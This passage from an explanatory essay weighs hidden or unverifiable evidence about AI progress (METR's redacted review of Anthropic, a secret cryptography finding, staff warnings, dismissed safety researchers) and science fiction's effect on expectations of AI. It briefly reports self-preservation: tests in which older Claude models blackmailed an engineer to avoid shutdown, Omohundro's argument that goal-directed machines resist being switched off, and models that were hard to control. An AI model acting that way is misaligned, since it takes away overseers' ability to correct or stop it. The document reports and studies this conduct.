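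A reader can dispute how METR analysed the test scores, which on their own fit anything from hardly any acceleration to almost a tripling. But METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. In an ordinary scientific dispute, a critic could propose a better interpretation, but here the critic doesn't know what the evidence is. The redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 mattered much less, since Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said that none of them had affected its conclusions.

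So readers have to judge METR instead, which puts them back in the position of Goldman's novice. According to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment from AI companies and relies on donations, but it accepts access to their models and free use of them. METR disclosed that it could lose future access if it complained about redactions. It also disclosed that one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities.

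The best reason to trust METR is that it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on the same risks didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. In November, METR reviewed Anthropic's August report and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that summer's models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

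That threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress, plausibly because of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private statements about it. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement wasn't false, but it gave readers much less reason for concern than the private one would have. Readers learned of the difference only because an outsider had read both versions.

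### A discovery with no details

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that AI had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't identify which cryptography. They said that their researchers had made the discoveries separately while testing unreleased models, and that they had told the American government. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates. They say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, aren't an immediate threat to the public, and don't affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography.

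Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed the news. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

This is stronger evidence than the companies' word alone, because the agency employs people who can assess such a claim and has no AI models to sell. But it learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and outsiders can't tell whether British specialists repeated the work or relied on what the Americans told them. The word "valid" also contains no detail that a sceptic could dispute, whereas METR published a figure, a range and a list of what it had to leave out, so a sceptic can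 at least argue about whether 1.4 is a better estimate than 1.9.

The companies also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. This is further evidence, because people rarely bring forward an expensive job for a danger they have made up. However, governments were already urging everyone to move because of quantum computers, and the British agency has kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

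If the attack is practical, the companies could prove that it works without revealing how. Someone with a fast way to factor large numbers, for example, could publish the factors of a number far too large for any known method, and anyone could multiply them to check. But this would show attackers which kind of algorithm to study. It also wouldn't work for a weakness that somewhat reduces the computation an attack needs but still leaves it impractical.

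In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) proposes instead that governments brief cryptographers and leave them free to talk. Soghoian complains that the experts who could explain the problem are staying quiet while other people panic. Giving more specialists access would provide more opinions to compare, but each briefing would also make a leak more likely.

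### Staff warnings and three dismissals

On 24 November 2026 Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. It reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some of these models had been hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

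These employees may know more about the danger than anyone else, but readers have little way to judge their claims. We don't know who they are, which tests they have seen, or whether "many" means 30 people or 500. A reporter can confirm that a source works at a company, but usually can't inspect the model. Anonymity also prevents the employees from building a track record, so readers can't hold past false alarms against them as they could with a named researcher.

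Executives make claims under their own names, but outsiders usually can't see the evidence behind them. A securities filing deserves somewhat more weight than an interview or an essay, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. Anthropic wrote in one such filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for acceleration, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected of future models rather than on what it had observed.

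Employees who publicly disagree with their company can lose their jobs, and outsiders may not be able to find out why. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

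Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the messages and the rules. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work, and a company can enforce the rule in good faith and still frighten other employees. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement on safety. If they are right, this also harms outside evaluators, who depend on employees being willing to answer their questions. Silence from OpenAI's staff would also be weaker evidence that all is well.

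### How far to move on a claim nobody can inspect

Suppose a reader gives a 25 per cent chance that AI has doubled the pace of research at some company, then hears someone say that it has. The reader's new estimate again depends on the likelihood ratio. The percentages in this table are invented to illustrate how much the source matters.

| Who says it | Would say it if true | Would say it if false | Reader's new estimate |
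|---|---|---|---|
| A chief executive who always talks this way | 95% | 90% | 26% |
| Anonymous staff, through a reporter | 60% | 40% | 33% |
| An outside evaluator with access | 70% | 20% | 54% |

Companies can gain by understating their progress as well as by overstating it. Fast progress attracts investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR's assessment came out. But admitting to fast progress can also trigger a company's own safety commitments, invite regulation and show rivals what is possible. A denial should therefore not change readers' estimates much either. If the company would deny a doubling 60 per cent of the time when it had happened and 90 per cent of the time when it hadn't, a denial should lower the estimated probability of a doubling only from 25 to about 18 per cent.

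AI companies can understate their findings in public, though people who distrust them often assume they exaggerate. In the case of Anthropic's August report, the private estimate was closer to a doubling than the public wording suggested. A reader who can't tell whether a company is overstating or understating should stay close to what other evidence supports, which may be higher or lower than the company's figure.

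In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says he thinks outsiders waited too long. People inside the companies had been saying for some time that what they knew was alarming, so he thinks METR's findings should have surprised nobody. His logic is sound, because outsiders, like the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, can't coherently keep a low estimate while expecting to raise it soon. But it wasn't obvious that the insiders' claims would be confirmed. By Mowshowitz's account, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

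People also reacted very differently to the same redacted report. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and hadn't seen the unredacted version, called it the most important update about AI risk "in the last couple of years" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Crunch time is now more than ever*). Many sceptics were unmoved, as Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Since neither Cotra nor these sceptics could see the missing evidence, some of the difference must come from how much they trust METR and what they already believed.

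Much of this evidence won't stay secret, because companies usually release a model, or a better one, within months, and outsiders can then test it. Anyone who records what insiders say about unreleased models can later score those claims like other forecasts. But according to Axios, employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, in which case outsiders might never be able to test them.

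## What science fiction does to expectations

Almost anyone can picture an AI model going wrong, usually with help from films, though few people will ever test an unreleased one. AI researchers complain that films make the public afraid of the wrong things, while critics complain that forecasters have mistaken what happens in films for what will happen. Both complaints are partly claims that films influence what people expect, and the evidence for that influence is different for researchers, companies and the public.

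### What AI researchers read

Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar at the University of Cambridge, and her co-author Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard interviewed 20 AI researchers in Britain about what they read and watched, and gathered existing evidence about other researchers. *Tell me what you read (or watch) and I will tell you* (Dillon, 2022) describes six areas of the researchers' work in which literature played a part.

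| Area | An example |
|---|---|
| Research | William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* made one team think about a "cooler interface", though it didn't supply their research ideas |
| Choice of career | Isaac Asimov's stories made one researcher want to be a real-life Susan Calvin, his fictional expert on robots |
| Community | A major research centre named two common areas after Asimov and the novelist Iain M. Banks, and one researcher took this as a hint to read them |
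| Explaining AI to the public | Researchers used films such as *The Terminator* as examples, or had to explain why they were misleading |
| Ethics | One researcher used Andrei Tarkovsky's films to think about the nature of minds |
| Imagining future societies | Researchers mentioned Banks's Culture novels, in which people live at leisure among far more intelligent machines |

Dillon doubts the more famous stories of novelists inventing technologies. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the communications satellite in a 1945 letter to the magazine *Wireless World*, though he is often credited with inventing it in his fiction. Marvin Minsky did try to build a lift into space from Clarke's fiction. He worked on it for six months with scientists at an American laboratory and failed.

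Twenty interviews can show that fiction influences some researchers in these ways, but not how many or how strongly. People who already like robots are more likely to read about them, so a researcher who credits Asimov for their career choice might have made it anyway. Dillon accepts that her categories need further testing. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction and AI, reports that Omar Mubin and colleagues searched the computing literature for 18 popular fictional robots and found 121 mentions in 102 papers. The robots appeared more often in philosophical papers than in technical ones, which suggests that researchers use them more for discussing AI than for building it.

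Some researchers have written fiction or helped to make it. In the mid-1960s, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". He remarked that people outside science fiction seldom made this point, and added that it was "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". Good and Minsky both later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* gives further examples. Minsky recalled that after reading Asimov's story "Runaround" in 1942 he "never stopped thinking about how minds might work". He later co-wrote a thriller, and John McCarthy wrote a short story about a robot and a baby.

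Vernor Vinge taught mathematics and computer science in San Diego and wrote novels. Dillon names Vinge's novella *True Names* as an influence on people who worked on virtual reality. In a 1993 paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this the "singularity" and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Because he gave dates, readers can hold him to this prediction in a way they can't hold him to the events in his novels.

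If many AI researchers got their picture of AGI from the same few novels, Goldman's warning about experts who repeat one another applies to that picture too. Claims based on measurement are much less affected. Fiction may have influenced which abilities people thought worth measuring, but it doesn't change METR's figures for the length of tasks AI can complete.

### From the screen to the sales pitch

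Companies borrow from science fiction more deliberately. In *What fiction does within and outside technoscience*, Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert (2026) use the term "fictional technofutures" for plots and images that companies, policymakers and researchers take from science fiction to explain or justify a new technology.

Their example is the computer in the 2002 film *Minority Report*, which Tom Cruise operates by waving his hands. In the film, the computer is science fiction. When an engineer mentions it to explain a design, it becomes a fictional technofuture. If a laboratory then puts it on a research roadmap, it becomes a sociotechnical fiction, which is what Belsunces Gonçalves called AGI in *Deep Hype*.

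References to science fiction help engineers describe products that don't exist yet. An investor who has seen *Minority Report* knows roughly what an engineer means by mentioning it. In 2013, Jeff Bezos unveiled Amazon's delivery drones and said that they looked like science fiction but weren't, which made them sound both exciting and close to ready. He hoped that they would be delivering parcels in four or five years, but Amazon didn't start regular deliveries to American customers until late 2022.

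Sam Altman has called AI the technology people "always wanted", and added that "Sci-Fi has been talking about this for a very long time". Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert object that science fiction writers often use AI as a metaphor for social problems, while Altman treats their stories as predictions of a product. A good example is the 2013 film *Her*, in which a lonely man falls in love with a talking AI assistant that eventually leaves him. In May 2024, on the day OpenAI demonstrated an assistant that could hold a spoken conversation, Altman posted the word "her". Scarlett Johansson, who voices the assistant in the film, then complained that one of OpenAI's voices sounded eerily like her own, and said she had turned down Altman's request to provide a voice. OpenAI denied imitating her but stopped using the voice.

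Cases like these show that executives borrow from science fiction, but they don't show how much this influences investors or customers. Researchers would have to compare similar pitches with and without science fiction references to find out.

Belsunces Gonçalves and Mehnert go further and write that AGI itself "can be regarded as fictional", partly because writers such as Kurzweil and Bostrom describe it as almost godlike. But those descriptions concern superintelligence, and a machine could match people at most cognitive tasks without being godlike. Their examples of sociotechnical fictions also include nuclear fusion, which powers the Sun, so here too we can't tell from the label whether AGI is possible.

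### What students could picture and what they expected

When someone says that the future of AI will be "like *The Matrix*", they may be making a prediction or just naming the first thing that comes to mind. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) designed their interviews in *Envisioning AI futures* to distinguish between the two.

They interviewed 60 students aged 19 to 23 at universities in Budapest, 30 of them before the release of ChatGPT and 30 after it. They left out science and technology students and anyone who worked in IT. Each student first imagined a negative and a positive long-term future with AI and robots, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, the students said what they actually expected.

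Most interviewees found the negative futures much easier to describe. They talked about uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing useful left to do. About a third sometimes named a well-known film or series and assumed the interviewer would understand. Their descriptions of positive futures were mostly either short and vague or limited to small improvements on the present, such as robots that cook and clean. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the "AI futures imagination gap".

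Most of the students thought the frightening futures were exaggerated, and typically put them 100 to 200 years away if they could happen at all. They thought helpful household robots were much more likely.

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction unprompted, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight said it hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. One student had never seen *The Terminator* and still felt influenced by it. Only two students thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. The usual view was that the films greatly exaggerate a real problem.

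Vicsek and Pinter asked young Hungarians about both the futures they imagined and the futures they expected, and found that people can think with the help of a story they don't believe. Had they asked only about imagined futures, they might have concluded that young Hungarians expect a war with robots, and had they asked only about expectations, that films hardly matter. Readers of opinion polls about AI should therefore check which of the two the pollsters asked about. Forecasters need the distinction as well, because they can mistake an easily pictured future for a likely one, much as people do in the conjunction fallacy.

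These interviews can't show that films caused the gap, because Vicsek and Pinter had no comparison group of people who grew up without such films. Disasters may be easier to describe than a contented society, a difficulty storytellers faced long before anyone wrote about robots. Sixty students in one city also can't represent the public.

The students in the second group relied less on films and more on their own experience of tools such as ChatGPT, and they talked more about misinformation and lost jobs. In 2021 and 2022, students often assumed that AI wouldn't be truly creative for the foreseeable future, but by 2024 this belief had largely disappeared. The two groups were different people interviewed in different years, so other things may have changed too. But Pintér describes an earlier study with a similar result, in which people's expectations and fears moved closer to what a real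 robot could do after they met one.

### Which studies can show cause

In spring 2020, a team at the University of Texas at Austin surveyed 1,222 people in the United States (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, 2022). People who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically were more likely to see real AI as a possible emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than to imagine it taking jobs or carrying out surveillance.

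Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* cites this survey as showing that entertainment "strongly shapes people's perceptions of AI". The survey can't show that, because although films may have given people these beliefs, someone who already expects a robot apocalypse will also tend to find a film about one realistic.

An experiment can separate these explanations by randomly assigning what people see. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran one in 2013 and published it in 2018. As they explain on the website Good Authority, they asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. They tested whether calling these weapons "killer robots" changed the answers. They also asked participants which science fiction films and series they had seen, half of them before the questions about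 weapons and half after.

Neither the label nor the order made a significant difference overall. Carpenter had already reached the same conclusion about the label, and argued that campaigners against the weapons were channelling public fear rather than manufacturing it. This is good evidence against a large effect, but a small one could have escaped notice. With 500 people in each half and opinion about evenly divided, the margin of error on the difference between the halves is:

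1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 500 + 0.25 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.06, or 6 percentage points

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons. But they had chosen what to watch, so this result has the same weakness as the Texas survey. Among the keenest viewers, those who answered the film questions first were even more opposed. Young and Carpenter controlled the order of the questions, so being reminded of the films probably caused the increase. However, a surprising result in a small part of a sample is more likely to be a fluke.

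Other surveys have had mixed results. In a survey of 1,541 Americans that Pintér summarises, people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of robots and AI. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) also used a nationally representative American sample in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. According to Pintér, they found that watching science fiction did not by itself predict support for AI. Support was higher among fans who followed technology news and lower among those who often discussed technology with other people.

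In another study in Pintér's review, 128 engineering students watched science fiction films and read an article about humans and robots. Almost half then said that a machine takeover was realistic. The study can't show whether the films changed their views because, as Pintér points out, nobody knows what they thought beforehand.

| Design | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Interviews | How people use stories to think about AI, but not what they would think without them |
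| A single survey | Whether viewers and non-viewers differ, but not why |
| Questions after a film, with no comparison | Almost nothing about the film's effect |
| Random assignment to a label, a reminder or a film | The short-term effect of that one thing |
| Following the same people for years | Whether viewing changes before opinions do, though something else may cause both |

Pintér concludes that science fiction gives the public a frame of reference for AI, but that its effects are complex and depend on factors such as the news people follow, the conversations they have and their culture. He found few experiments and no studies that followed people over a long period. Some of the complexity may therefore come from weak study designs, which can easily produce conflicting results.

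A popular remedy for frightening stories about AI is to imagine better futures. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI and other technologies, runs contests for hopeful stories about AI, according to Scientific American. Vicsek and Pinter recommend "backcasting", in which people agree on a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it. Both could help people decide what they want from AI. But if frightening films have little measurable effect on most people's opinions, hopeful stories may not have much effect either.

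### Evidence from things that never happened

Eliezer Yudkowsky warns about AI, but he dislikes comparisons with *The Terminator* as much as any critic does. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he complains that when advanced AI comes up, people mention a film or Asimov's robots more than half the time. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces his name for this mistake to a talk he gave in 2003.

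Yudkowsky's main objection is that stories can't express uncertainty. He illustrates it with a parody in which a hero boards an alien spacecraft carrying a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black disc with 45 per cent. Forecasters have to think this way, but no novelist could write a whole book like this. Writers also need a plot. He quotes Nick Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning, however likely that may be, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch.

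Yudkowsky also argues that a film can put a possibility on the table before anyone has found a reason to consider it. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a claim. Suppose a future as specific as the one in *The Matrix* starts with odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. After 98 bits of evidence, the odds are:

(1 ÷ 2¹⁰⁰) × 2⁹⁸ = 1 ÷ 4

Six more bits would raise the odds to 16 to 1. So nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the possibility worth discussing. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will put us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has taken the possibility from a film without first gathering that evidence. Nobody can count the bits for a claim like this, but the point doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

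According to Yudkowsky, people who make this mistake usually don't believe the film but still treat it as a precedent, as if its events had happened on another planet. He once made the mistake himself, in a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much cleverer. Someone mentioned a character in one of Vinge's novels who had this technology but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised they were arguing about the abilities of someone who didn't exist. At most, the character was weak evidence of what Vinge believed.

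The warning applies to comforting stories too. In most films people get a chance to fight back, because audiences want to see it. Somebody who assumes we would get that chance in reality is also generalising from fiction.

Yudkowsky doesn't object to fiction itself. Between 2010 and 2015 he wrote a long, popular Harry Potter story to teach readers his methods of reasoning. A story can be a good way to explain an argument if the argument still works without the story.

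### When a forecast sounds like a film

People who call a forecast a story don't always mean that it resembles fiction. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply to people who say that their work at the AI company Mechanize will destroy the world. They use the title to object that nobody can test their opponents' claims, and they could make that objection even if science fiction didn't exist.

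Resemblance to fiction counts against a claim when people are likely to repeat exciting claims on weaker evidence than dull ones. To take invented figures, suppose forecasters would make a true claim 80 per cent of the time, whether it was dull or thrilling, but would make a false claim 10 per cent of the time if it was dull and 40 per cent of the time if it was thrilling. A reader who had given each claim a 10 per cent chance should raise the dull one to about 47 per cent after hearing it, but the thrilling one only to about 18 per cent. The reader should discount the thrilling claim, but still find it more likely than before.

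A forecast should also lose credibility if it contains details that serve only a story, such as machines with human bodies or a hatred of their makers. One way to check is to remove those details and see whether the reasons still support the rest. *Echoes of myth and magic* quotes the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its makers designed it very carefully. Omohundro bases this argument on how systems with goals behave, so a critic has to answer it even though it resembles a film plot, perhaps by showing that developers can reliably train a robot to accept being switched off.

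A claim's resemblance to science fiction means very little without evidence that the claim came from a story or spread because of one. Science fiction writers have imagined so many futures that almost any big change will resemble one of them. In 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel about a war with "atomic bombs". The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction a year later. It would have been a mistake in 1940 to dismiss the atomic bomb because it came from a novel, or to rely on the novel for the details, since Wells's bombs kept exploding for weeks.

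Scientists have also used the comparison to dismiss the public. The sociologist Jenny Kitzinger, whose research Pintér summarises, interviewed scientists and policymakers and argued that science fiction serves as an "alibi". Scientists can blame it for people's fears of new technology and dismiss those fears without discussing them. In an earlier study of 20 British focus groups, Kitzinger and Emma Hughes found that people often mentioned science fiction ironically or critically, and used it more to illustrate a point than as a source of facts. Young and Carpenter similarly found that few people gave science fiction as a reason to fear autonomous weapons. Most had moral, philosophical or tactical objections. Vicsek and Pinter warn that people may ignore real concerns about AI because those concerns sound like a film.

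A literary scholar is probably better than an engineer at noticing when a forecaster has borrowed a plot from science fiction. But judging the rest of the forecast often takes technical knowledge. Judging Omohundro's claim, for example, requires knowing whether developers can train a machine to accept being switched off, and literary expertise can't settle that.

### Experiments on technology that doesn't exist yet

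Some questions that novelists explore can be studied in a laboratory. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) want behavioural scientists to simulate future technologies, randomly assign people to different versions of them, and measure what those people think and do. They hope this "science fiction science" will ease the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easiest to steer when we know least about its effects.

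Starting in 2016, before people could use self-driving cars in everyday life, researchers asked participants what such a car should do if it couldn't avoid an accident. People wanted cars in general to save as many lives as possible, but they preferred to buy ones that protected their passengers. A later online version of the study collected more than 40 million decisions from around the world.

Other researchers studied cooperation with machines using a repeated game in which each player can help or exploit the other. People cooperated less with machines than with other people, even when the machines were benevolent, because they thought exploiting machines was acceptable. Some of this work was done years before AI agents were common.

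Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that the method's main weakness is its reliance on a future that may never exist. Psychologists usually worry that their findings will become less accurate as the world changes, but here they have to hope that the findings will become accurate later. Participants may also be bad at predicting their own reactions, as the adversarial collaboration on AI risk suggested, so watching what people do in a realistic simulation should be more informative than asking them what they would do.

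Experiments like these could test some claims about AGI's effects. For example, researchers could give office workers an "AI" manager that human experts secretly operate, and see how long the workers keep checking its decisions. The results would be relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations change slowly. Social scientists would be better qualified than AI researchers to design the study. Such experiments can't show whether AGI is possible or when anyone will build it.

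Language models learn from fiction too, and researchers can control what a model reads far more closely than what a person reads. In tests, some older Claude models blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspected that the models had learned what to expect of AI largely from science fiction. They trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on new stories about well-behaved AI, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. That drop combines the effects of the documents and the stories. In a related experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to the other training material cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and the team doesn't yet know which features of the stories reduced the misconduct.
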